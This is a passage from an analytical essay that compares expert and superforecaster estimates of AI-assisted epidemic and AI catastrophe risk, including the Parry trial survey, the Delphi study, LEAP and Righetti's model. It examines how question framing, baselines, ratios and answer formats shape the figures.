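In the first survey, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. If the 35 people who changed their minds had been equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would happen less than 1% of the time. But the drop in the median is small enough to depend on who is in the sample. Parry and colleagues put the initial median at 0.2% in one chart, and explain in a footnote that this is because the chart covers all 77 people and not only the 65. In their main text, however, they give 0.3% for the full group too.

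The trial may not explain all of the change. By the second survey, respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the laboratory results. Someone who had answered 5% and learned that the median was 0.3% might have lowered their forecast for that reason alone. The middle half of the answers also moved much closer together, which could reflect either the shared evidence or a reluctance to stand out.

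A small change in the forecasts is reasonable. The trial tested the models of mid-2025, but the question was about 2028, so a respondent could accept that those models gave novices little help and still expect later models to be much better. Someone whose main worry was laboratory accidents or state weapons programmes had no reason to change their forecast, because the trial had no bearing on either. Respondents cut their forecasts of whether novices could make a virus by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

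### The best predictors and the rest

People who understood laboratory work better might also have had better-founded views on epidemics. To check, Parry and colleagues scored everyone's forecasts on 12 questions that the trial had settled, using a rule that rewards both accuracy and precision. They then selected the top 15 forecasters, about a fifth of the sample: ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

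These 15 initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, somewhat below the 0.3% for the full sample. Although they had all predicted the trial well, they still disagreed widely about the risk, with an interquartile range of 0.01% to 0.725%. All 12 questions were about the same trial, so a person who happened to expect low success rates would have scored well on many of them.

After seeing the results, six of the 15 (40%) lowered their outbreak forecasts, eight kept them and one raised theirs. The group's median fell to 0.10%. Of the other 50 respondents, 20 (also 40%) lowered their forecasts, 22 kept them and eight raised them.

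If surprise at the trial's results had been the main reason people lowered their forecasts, those who best predicted the results should have lowered theirs less often, because they had less reason to be surprised. Fifteen people are too few to rule out surprise as the main reason, but the pattern suggests that other people's forecasts, or other news during those three months, may have had as much influence as the trial. It is a separate question how much weight to give accuracy on laboratory questions when judging forecasts of something as rare as an epidemic.

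### What a more worrying trial would mean

Respondents also estimated the outbreak risk for several possible results of a 2026 repeat of the trial, with the same design but newer AI models.

| Assumed result of the repeat trial | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% complete the core tasks | 0.3% |
| 25% with AI, 5% with the internet only | 0.7% |
| 50% complete the core tasks | 1.3% |

The forecast risk therefore slightly more than doubles when laboratory success rises five-fold, and roughly quadruples when success rises ten-fold. The risk may grow more slowly than the success rate because much of it doesn't depend on novices. The three medians lie close to a straight line, on which the risk is 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of success in the trial. At a success rate of 5%, novices' skill would then account for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points of risk.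 Multiplying that 0.1 by five and adding the other 0.2 gives 0.7%. Few respondents probably did this calculation, but it shows that the answers are consistent.

Righetti's model produces a similar result because it separates people with biology doctorates from those without. If laboratory success rose five-fold for everyone without a doctorate, and nothing else changed, the annual probability of an epidemic would roughly double, because the risk from people with doctorates would stay the same. Adding the risks from states and accidents to the model would make the proportional increase even smaller.

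Respondents may also have expected most of the newly skilled novices to fail at later stages of an attack. They may have allowed for safeguards such as safety classifiers, which the models in the trial did not have.

It is less clear that respondents distinguished carefully between levels of skill. Their 1.3% for half of novices completing the core tasks is almost the same as the 1.25% for the influenza scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. Making influenza from start to finish is harder than completing three separate exercises with a harmless virus, so the influenza scenario should have produced a higher estimate. The figures may be close because the surveys used different people and slightly different definitions of the event, and because most respondents in the later survey thought success in the trial would correlate closely with the ability to make influenza.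 But people in both surveys may also have given a figure a little over 1% without weighing the details.

The respondents did not expect such results soon. After learning how the first trial had gone, they predicted that 7% of AI users would succeed if researchers repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Three-quarters gave 15% or less for 2030, well below the 25% in the middle scenario. They may have overcorrected for the first trial's results. Respondents to the 2025 survey had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 2026 models seem to avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back.

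The 7% forecast remains untested, since no results from a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appear to have been published by November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to write plans for reconstructing a virus. The Beam group's plans scored lower, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's own laboratory trials, for more capable models, were still at an early stage.

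Part of the delay comes from the time and money a trial takes. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and AI companies released four new frontier models during it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker written tests that companies can use before each release.

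## Two 2026 panels that asked about AI catastrophes in general

Two larger panels reported in 2026 on the risk of AI disasters of any kind, including those involving biological weapons. In a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, experts gave an average 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks within five years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and a 1% chance if it progresses rapidly.

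Neither panel gave a probability for an AI-enabled epidemic, although the 21% is easy to mistake for one. LEAP is more useful here, mainly because its scenarios are another way to separate AI's contribution from the rest of the risk.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which participants answer a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. They then see how the group answered and why, and can revise their answers in the next round. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from a misunderstood definition. But answers after the first round are no longer independent. Opinions may converge because people have learned something, or because they don't like to stand out.

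The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They were therefore specialists in AI risk who were not selected for knowledge of biology. Some nominated themselves through a public form. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, particularly about their own speciality.

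For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, lists ten kinds of harm that could count. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, participants had to use the level of the most severe one.

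The researchers include biological weapons in a risk they call "weapons & cyberattacks" for short. It covers the use of AI to develop or deploy malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

The 21% is the average for this risk under "business as usual", in which governments and organisations carry on as they are but add no new measures against AI risks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. In a second scenario, with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the average falls to 12%. Assuming a constant risk over the five years, the annual rates are:

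1 − 0.79^(1/5) = 4.6% without added measures

1 − 0.88^(1/5) = 2.5% with them

### Why the 21% is not a biological risk

A respondent might give a 20% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage, and a 1% chance to an AI-assisted epidemic that kills a million people. If the two are independent, this person's answer for AI catastrophes in general would be about 21%. Someone who swapped the two probabilities would give the same answer, so the published average is compatible with almost any share of the risk being biological.

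Samotsvety avoided this problem by asking about each cause separately. Its forecasters gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people within ten years, or about 2.5% a year. They could compare this with the four such pandemics in the past hundred years. If the whole 4.6% from the Delphi study were biological, AI-assisted attacks would be almost twice as likely as natural pandemics of that size. Few of the experts can have meant that, since no deliberate attack has ever caused a pandemic.

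Financial losses could account for much of the 21%. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Even the higher threshold may not be very high for cyberattacks, because the question did not say that the harm had to come from a single event. In the LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median forecasts were $25 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2028 and $46 billion for 2031. Interpolating linearly between these forecasts gives a total of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. Not all of these losses will involve AI, and the Delphi study treats fraud as a separate risk. Still,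 a participant who added up the damage over five years could reach the catastrophic level without assuming any deaths.

The risk of a human-caused epidemic could be higher than 21%, because that figure leaves out laboratory accidents and attackers who don't use AI. An epidemic that killed 200,000 people would also fall below the threshold for deaths, though it might well qualify through its economic cost. And some participants may have counted biological weapons under another risk, "dangerous capabilities", which covers what AI systems can do whether or not a person misuses them. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both headings. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, but adding it to the 21% would count some disasters twice.

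The Delphi participants estimated only the harm from AI and not the risk without AI, so the 21% also doesn't measure how much AI adds to the risk. If a state laboratory used a chatbot to make a weapon it could have made anyway, the resulting deaths would still count in full.

The fall from 21% to 12% measures the expected effect of mitigation, and even that is hard to interpret. The researchers deliberately kept their description of the measures short, and they accept that participants may have imagined different policies, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders or a voluntary code for software companies.

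### How the answers produce a high average

The panel's figures are means, and Saeri and colleagues report that participants disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. A few very high answers could therefore have raised the 21% figure substantially.

The format may also have raised the figures. People who divide points among several options tend towards an even split when they are unsure, and an even split over five severity levels puts 20% on catastrophe. The average severity for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49 on the five-point scale, whereas an even split would give 3, so the participants did not simply spread their points evenly. But an unsure participant would still have had to move far from an even split to give catastrophe a probability of 1%, let alone 0.1%.

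Other results also suggest that participants found it hard to give low probabilities. Even with the added measures, the average estimate for each of the 24 risks was at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 71% (1 − 0.95^24). The researchers warn against combining the figures like this, because one disaster could count under several headings or set off another, and they did not ask participants about the combined chance. They describe the averages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

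Press coverage did not always distinguish between levels of harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that with mitigation "the chances of them [AI harms] happening remained above 10%". The 10% figure applies only to catastrophic harm, and only five of the 24 risks stayed above it. The experts thought less serious harm was much more likely.

The study is better evidence of how the risks rank, which is what it was designed to measure. All participants, whatever their speciality, also chose the three risks that worried them most, and 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. This result doesn't depend on the five-level scale, but it still combines biology with everything else in the category.

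### LEAP's question about smaller disasters

LEAP is a long-running survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including leading AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Like the Delphi study, LEAP did not select its experts for expertise in biology.

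The experts' 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 comes from the ninth survey, Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's 35%. Superforecasters are rarely more pessimistic than experts about AI. The low threshold may explain why they were here, since one bad failure in a transport or hospital system could meet it, and superforecasters are used to starting from how often accidents happen.

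The Forecasting Research Institute published no separate probability for a biological event, but it did report which kinds of event the forecasters had in mind. They most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by events involving military systems that use AI. Deliberate weaponisation of AI by people ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. Biological attacks are presumably only part of that lower group, so biology probably contributes little to the 62%.

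The timing forecasts allow a rough comparison with the Delphi study. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about a 16% chance of an event by 2031 for experts (0.62 × 0.25) and 18% for superforecasters. Both figures are slightly below the Delphi study's 21%, but they should be well above it, because the LEAP question covers AI-driven events of every kind and has a death threshold 20,000 times lower, with the same financial threshold. Part of the reason may be that the Delphi study reports means, includes harms such as loss of privacy and does not require the harm to come from a single event. Even so, the comparison is another reason not to take the 21% literally.

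### Slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 also had a question about a much larger AI-related catastrophe, one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, or 8,000 times the threshold in the epidemic surveys. Panellists answered for different scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks.

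The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for these scenarios. The last two columns are worked out from them.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 |

The estimates in the first row average about 0.02% a year with slow progress and 0.2% a year with rapid progress over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030.

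The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress would increase risk roughly five-fold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is larger. The ratio is probably smaller in later years partly because the scenarios specify AI's progress only until 2030. A world with slow progress until then might still develop very powerful AI in the 2040s. By 2100, the comparison is mostly between getting such AI early and getting it late, and many experts may expect similar dangers in the end. The 2030 row compares the two levels of AI more directly, but the most powerful systems would have had little time to do harm by then.

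In written comments, both optimists and pessimists said faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether anything could kill a tenth of humanity before smaller disasters led to tighter rules.

The panel also forecast catastrophes of this size from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI-related catastrophes, which leaves about five points for other causes. With slow progress, the median for AI-related catastrophes was 2%, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of just under 7%, again with about five points from other causes. This arithmetic with medians is rough, but it suggests that most of the extra eight points of AI-related risk under rapid progress are additional risk. If the experts had expected rapid progress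 to turn ordinary engineered pandemics into "AI-related" ones, the risk from other causes should have shrunk.

### Pace compared with a test result

The 2025 biosecurity survey used a benchmark result as its AI condition, and its baseline was an unconditional forecast that already included some chance of that result. LEAP specifies the general level of AI in both of its scenarios, so respondents don't have to decide how much AI progress the baseline contains. The slow scenario serves as the baseline, but it still includes AI. When Murphy and colleagues introduced LEAP's scenarios in 2025, slow progress meant that AI stayed close to its level at the time.

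This choice of baseline makes the ratios look larger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% with slow progress, 0.3% with moderate progress and 1% with rapid progress, and the three scenarios have probabilities of 28%, 49% and 23%. The unconditional forecast is then:

0.28 × 0.08% + 0.49 × 0.3% + 0.23 × 1% = 0.4%

In LEAP, the forecast risk under rapid progress is 12.5 times the risk under slow progress, but only 2.5 times the unconditional forecast. So these ratios are not comparable with the five-fold rise in the 2025 survey, and the two surveys also asked about different events.

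The 0.3% in this example is invented. The three scenario probabilities come from LEAP's first survey, which asked panellists to forecast what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for how AI had progressed. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, and Murphy and colleagues initially reported these as the chances the average expert gave to each scenario. But someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% for rapid if they expected the panel to disagree over the label. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The forecasts of catastrophe under each scenario don't depend on these probabilities, but any unconditional figure that combines those forecasts does.

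A scenario about the pace of progress also covers far more than a test result. If AI matches the best humans at everything by 2030, it can advise an amateur on growing viruses, but it can also design new ones, run a laboratory through robots, develop vaccines and upset the balance of power between states. The difference between the rapid and slow forecasts reflects the net effect of all these changes, including any benefits for defence. Respondents given a benchmark result may infer many of the same changes, but the LEAP panellists had less to infer because their scenario stated how capable AI was in general.

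Pace scenarios also go out of date more slowly. AI met the virology condition of the 2025 survey within months, but one surprising score is less likely to make a general description of AI in 2030 obsolete. However, nobody can measure whether the world is on the rapid path, and people may disagree about it even in 2030, whereas a company about to release a model can run a virology test that week. The scenarios also don't specify which ability a regulator would need to restrict.

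The Delphi participants assumed a policy, either business as usual or pragmatic mitigation, and judged for themselves how AI was likely to progress, while the LEAP panellists assumed a pace of progress and judged for themselves what policies would follow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The LEAP estimate of 1% for rapid progress therefore probably allows for some new safeguards, which the Delphi estimate of 21% for business as usual excludes by definition.

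LEAP's results set a ceiling on the experts' estimate of one biological risk. An AI-enabled pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is one kind of AI-related catastrophe, so no respondent can coherently think it more likely than the whole category. The experts' median for such a pandemic by 2030 should therefore be no higher than 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. This holds only if panellists counted attacks in which a person uses AI as a tool. They might not have, because the institute describes the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" as well as "AI-related". The ceiling also doesn't apply to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which could be many times more likely.

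## How the estimates compare once the questions are aligned

For a large human-caused epidemic, the recent surveys and Righetti's model give a baseline risk of 0.1% to 0.3% a year, which rises to between 0.6% and 1.5% under most of the AI conditions. These figures agree less than they seem to, because they describe different events and many of the same people contributed to them. Under the 2025 survey's condition, the model also gives a much higher risk than the respondents did.

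The table puts the estimates on an annual footing, assuming a constant risk wherever the original period is longer than a year.

| Source | Event and threshold | Causes counted | Period | Baseline assumes | Condition | Baseline, a year | With condition, a year | Change, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar | Major biological attack, "numerous fatalities" | Terrorists | 5 years from 2005 | Unconditional | None | 2.1% | – | – | – |
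| Sandberg and Bostrom | Engineered pandemic, 1 million deaths | Any | 2008 to 2100 | Unconditional | None | 0.39% | – | – | – |
| Clancy, tournament experts | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | Any | To 2030 | Unconditional | None | 0.18% | – | – | – |
| Clancy, tournament superforecasters | The same | Any | To 2030 | Unconditional | None | 0.04% | – | – | – |
| Williams, tournament superforecasters | Biological weapons kill over 100,000 | Deliberate attacks by anyone | To 2050 | Unconditional | None | 0.7% | – | – | – |
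| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 experts | Epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Any human cause | 2028 | Unconditional | AI matches top team on the VCT | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 5 |
| | The same | Any human cause | 2028 | Unconditional | AI lets 50% of non-experts make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| | The same | Any human cause | 2028 | Unconditional | The same, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
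| Righetti, model | Epidemic, over 10,000 deaths | 1 to 5 people, deliberate | Any one year | Today's AI | AI Lab & Ops Coach | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.9 | 7 |
| | The same | The same | Any one year | Today's AI | With virus discovery as well | 0.15% | 1.3% | 1.15 | 8.7 |
| Righetti, six experts | The same | The same | Any one year | Today's AI | AI Lab & Ops Coach | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 3 |
| | The same | The same | Any one year | Today's AI | With virus discovery as well | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6 | 4 |
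| Righetti, all eleven reviewers | The same | The same | Any one year | Today's AI | AI Lab & Ops Coach | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 6 |
| Parry and colleagues | Outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | Any human cause | 2028 | Repeat trial finds 5% success | 25% success with AI | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| | The same | Any human cause | 2028 | The same | 50% success | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | Misuse of AI | 5 years | No new measures | Pragmatic mitigation | 4.6% | 2.5% | −2.1 | 0.5 |
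| LEAP | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | AI | To 2030 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| LEAP | AI-driven event, 50 deaths or $100 billion | AI | To 2050 | Unconditional | None | 3.9% | – | – | – |

The figures from Saeri and colleagues are means, and the others are medians. The 0.7% in the Williams row comes from an expected number of attacks, so a war with several such attacks would count more than once.

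### Points and ratios

The six experts who reviewed Righetti's model put the risk in his main AI scenario at 0.6% a year, as did the full group of eleven that includes them. But this is three times the experts' baseline of 0.2% and six times the full group's baseline of 0.1%. The difference between the baselines, equal to one epidemic in a thousand years, doubles the apparent relative effect of AI.

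The ratio is even less reliable because both figures are rounded. The full group's true ratio could be anywhere from 3.7 to 13, while the increase stays between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points.

LEAP has the largest ratio in the table and one of the smallest increases. Its median forecast for slow progress up to 2030 was 0.08%, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish that risk from 0.04%. With a forecast of 0.04%, the ratio would have been 25 instead of 12.5, while the increase over the whole period would have been 0.96 percentage points instead of 0.92.

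In Righetti's model, someone who thinks attempts are ten times as common will get ten times the increase in percentage points but the same seven-fold ratio. The ratio may therefore be the steadier summary of AI's effect for a single forecaster who is unsure how many attackers there are, but it works badly for comparing groups whose baselines are rounded and close to zero.

Comparing the increases in points rather than as ratios doesn't make the studies agree much better. Without LEAP, the Delphi study and the scenario with safeguards, the increases range from 0.4 to 1.2 points, a three-fold spread, and the ratios from 2.3 to 8.7, just under four-fold. The order does change. Righetti's virus-discovery scenario has the largest ratio, but the VCT scenario, which is fourth by ratio, has the largest increase in points. The uncertainty within a single study is much larger than these differences.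 Righetti estimates an increase of about one point in his main scenario, with a range from 0.1 to 10, which includes every increase in the table.

Percentage points of risk are comparable only between events of similar size. LEAP's increase of 0.2 points a year is for an event that kills at least 800 million people, so it adds about 1.6 million expected deaths a year. The increase in the VCT scenario adds at least 1,200. The events in the model and the 2025 survey are much closer in size, which allows a more careful comparison.

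### The model and the 2025 survey

Righetti makes this comparison himself in an appendix. He writes that he did not know the survey's 0.3% baseline when he made his own estimate of 0.15%, and suggests that laboratory accidents, which his model leaves out, explain part of the gap. For the main AI scenario, he compares his estimate of 1.05% with a rise to about 2% on the survey question he considers closest, and calls the results "largely similar".

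The 2% is higher than both AI-condition medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's memo, 1.5% and 1.25%, and may come from another of the thirteen scenarios or a different group of respondents. It is almost double the 1.05%, whereas using 1.25% would leave only a small gap. In the main text, Righetti also refers readers to the appendix for confirmation of his virus-discovery result, but according to the appendix the survey had no equivalent question.

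The different death thresholds explain little of the gap between the estimates. The survey's threshold is ten times higher than the model's, so aligning them lowers the model's figure and widens the gap, but only slightly. Righetti's 90% range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million, so about 95% of his epidemics would meet the survey's threshold. Counting only those lowers his baseline from 0.15% to 0.14% and his AI scenario from 1.05% to 1.0%.

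The low end of that range may be too high. Righetti assumes that epidemics follow a Pareto distribution, in which small ones greatly outnumber large ones. Elsewhere in his report, he cites past epidemics that killed between 10,000 and 100 million people, about 300,000 on average. If only half of the model's epidemics killed more than 100,000 people, its comparable baseline would be about 0.08%.

The same range allows a rough comparison at a million deaths. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution, half of the model's epidemics kill at least a million people. The implied average is 2.7 million deaths, close to Righetti's 2.5 million. The annual risk of an epidemic with at least a million deaths is then about 0.08% at baseline and 0.5% in the main AI scenario. Participants in the 2008 conference survey gave the equivalent of 0.39% a year for any engineered pandemic of that size, averaged over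 the rest of the century. The Delphi study's estimate of 4.6% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks is about nine times the model's 0.5%, but it also includes purely financial disasters.

#### What is left for everyone else

The survey and the model differ much more in the causes they cover than in their thresholds. The survey covers every human cause, including states, terrorist organisations, larger groups and accidents. Subtracting the model's adjusted baseline from the survey's leaves 0.16 points for all of these causes, or about half of the survey's total.

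With Righetti's estimates, the remainder under the AI conditions is 0.25 points in the influenza scenario and 0.5 in the VCT scenario. With the six experts' estimates, and ignoring the small adjustment for the threshold, the remainder is 0.1 points at baseline and 0.9 in the VCT scenario. AI could therefore raise the risk from everyone else by a factor of 1.6 or a factor of nine, depending on which estimates are used.

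Even a stable answer would be only illustrative, because the difference between two medians may not match anyone's opinion. Suppose three people put the total risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and the part due to lone actors at 0.09%, 0.28% and 0.15%. The medians are 0.3% and 0.15%, as in the survey and the model, and they differ by 0.15 percentage points. But these people attribute 0.01, 0.02 and 0.85 points to other causes, so the median is 0.02.

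The comparison also depends on whether it uses means or medians. The mean of Righetti's simulation is probably about 0.35%, which is higher than the survey's median for all causes combined. Subtracting that mean from the survey's median would give a negative risk for states and accidents.

The remainder might not come from other causes, because the survey's baseline can include expected progress in AI. If someone thinks the VCT condition is 10% likely, removing that progress lowers the 0.3% to about 0.17%. That is nearly the same as Righetti's figure, so expected progress in AI could explain the remainder as well as states and accidents could.

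The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made separate forecasts for states and non-state actors, with the same threshold of 100,000 deaths, which allows a partial check. They expected 0.038 attacks by non-state actors before the end of 2050, or about 0.14% a year, the same as Righetti's adjusted baseline. This gives some support to Righetti's estimate of the risk from non-state attackers, although the tournament also counted terrorist organisations. There is much less agreement about states. The superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks by states over the same period, or about 0.5% a year, which is more than the 2025 respondents gave to all human causes.

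#### Putting the survey's condition into the model

The two estimates also assume very different conditions, yet their results are close. Righetti's main scenario assumes that 11% of science graduates can make a virus, while the survey's influenza scenario assumes that 50% of non-experts can.

Suppose that half of the world's 20 million science graduates could make the virus, and keep the other inputs in Righetti's AI scenario the same. The annual risk from this group alone is:

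20 million × 50% × 26% × 0.06 per million × 20% = 3.1%

Without his assumption that better odds attract more attempts, the estimate would still be about 1.6%. Both figures exclude accidents, states, biologists with doctorates and people without a science degree, all of which the survey's 1.25% includes.

Respondents and the model therefore disagree by at least a factor of two about the effect of a given gain in laboratory skill, even though their headline figures are similar. Respondents may expect fewer people to attempt an attack, expect more of them to fail after the laboratory stage, or doubt that a suitable virus exists. They may also not have adjusted fully for a scenario as extreme as one involving half of all non-experts.

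### Shared people and shared evidence

These studies are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Righetti worked on both the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey and the laboratory trial, and Williams worked on both of the institute's epidemic surveys.

Righetti gave the survey answers very different weights when he used them to set his model's inputs. The median expert estimated only a 10% chance that a science graduate could obtain the DNA for a dangerous strain of influenza, even without mandatory screening. A large cluster of experts gave much higher figures, some of them citing private tests of the screening system. Righetti treated the result as a lower bound for operational success and used 26%, partly because the survey question covered graduates in general, not just those capable enough to succeed in the laboratory.

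For the number of deaths, he describes the survey as "a validation rather than an independent form of evidence".

He departed furthest from the survey on the rate of attempts. Respondents' answers for people with biology doctorates ranged from about one to 100 attempts a year per million, and Righetti thought some were so high that people must have misread the question. He chose 0.3. With one attempt per million and his other inputs unchanged, people with doctorates alone would create a risk of 0.4% a year:

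150,000 × 20% × 67% × 1 per million × 20% = 0.4%

That is higher than the survey's median for all human causes, so he did not reach a similar baseline by copying the survey. The two baselines agree partly because he set aside the answers that would have raised his model's estimate well above the survey's. His reasons are sensible, and he says he did not know the survey's baseline at the time, but a modeller who trusted those answers would have reported a clear disagreement with the survey.

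The reviewers are even less independent. Five of the eleven were superforecasters who had also been among the 22 superforecasters in the 2025 survey, and someone who had recently thought about a similar question would probably give a similar answer again. Righetti also showed all eleven reviewers his draft and contacted those whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies.

Righetti asked the reviewers to spend about ten minutes on "flash" estimates of the risk, after the introductory material but before the evidence for each input. Comparing those first guesses with the final answers could show how much the draft influenced the reviewers, and would be more informative about their independence than the final medians are.

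The reviewers' inputs differed from his. The median superforecaster thought attempts by science graduates were about three times as common as he did, but put the number of people without relevant degrees at little more than half his figure. The median expert put those people's chance of operational success at 5.5% to 40%, compared with his 10% to 70%. Both groups thought the chance of an epidemic taking off after a virus was released depended on the type of attacker, whereas he used one value for all types. Some of these differences cancel out when the model multiplies the inputs, so people can reach similar totals while holding quite different views about the sources of the risk.

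The later survey by Parry and colleagues involved more people and again produced a baseline of 0.3%, but it has different weaknesses. The institute had published the earlier 0.3% in July 2025, a month before Active Site proposed the new survey, so biosecurity experts who follow forecasts in their field could have read it. The later survey also used a broader definition, which should have raised its estimate a little if the two groups held the same views.

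It is safest to treat the reviewers' figures as corrections to Righetti's estimate and the later survey as a partial repeat of the earlier one. Counted this way, the table contains far fewer separate opinions than rows.

### Conditions, sequences and answer formats

The way researchers ask a question can also create or hide agreement. The strongest version of each type of AI condition led to a median estimate between 1.25% and 1.5%, perhaps because respondents were reacting to the general idea of very capable AI. A proper test would randomly assign respondents to one type of condition, because comparing separate surveys mixes the effect of the condition with differences between the samples.

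The 2025 survey asked the same people to consider thirteen scenarios. Someone who has just written 0.3%, and then reads about one advance after another, may feel that each advance ought to raise the number. People may also choose their later answers by comparing them with earlier ones, so a scenario could get a different answer if it were the only one they saw. Righetti's reviewers had only two AI scenarios, but one did not meaningfully distinguish between them, and another was afraid to "double-dip" by raising several inputs that the model would then multiply.

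The survey around the laboratory trial offers weak evidence that describing a scenario can in itself raise risk estimates. Respondents who knew the trial's results expected a 7% success rate in a 2026 repeat, so a rate of only 5% would be slightly reassuring. But Parry and colleagues report a median outbreak risk of 0.3% when respondents assumed the 5% rate, compared with 0.2% when they made no assumption about a repeat. The difference could easily be due to rounding or to who answered which question.

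#### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most striking evidence concerns the format of the answer. As part of the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100, compared with 1% from the superforecasters and 6% from the experts. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

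In a follow-up survey, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, although the event and the deadline were the same.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it doesn't show which had more influence. People who see the odds of a rare accident may anchor on them, whatever format they answer in. In the discussion below *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post on the tournament, one reader argued that the format would matter even with few examples, because most people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, so 0.1% feels low and one in a thousand feels high. Another reader had the opposite intuition. An experiment with four groups, one for each format with and without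 examples, could separate the two effects.

Research on how people read risks partly supports the first reader. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 review, cites evidence that people generally find a risk less worrying when it is written as "5%" than as "1 in 20". If one in a thousand sounds alarming, someone who wants to express a remote possibility will choose longer odds. But that research covers how people react to numbers they are given, and the differences it describes are far too small to explain a factor of 750,000.

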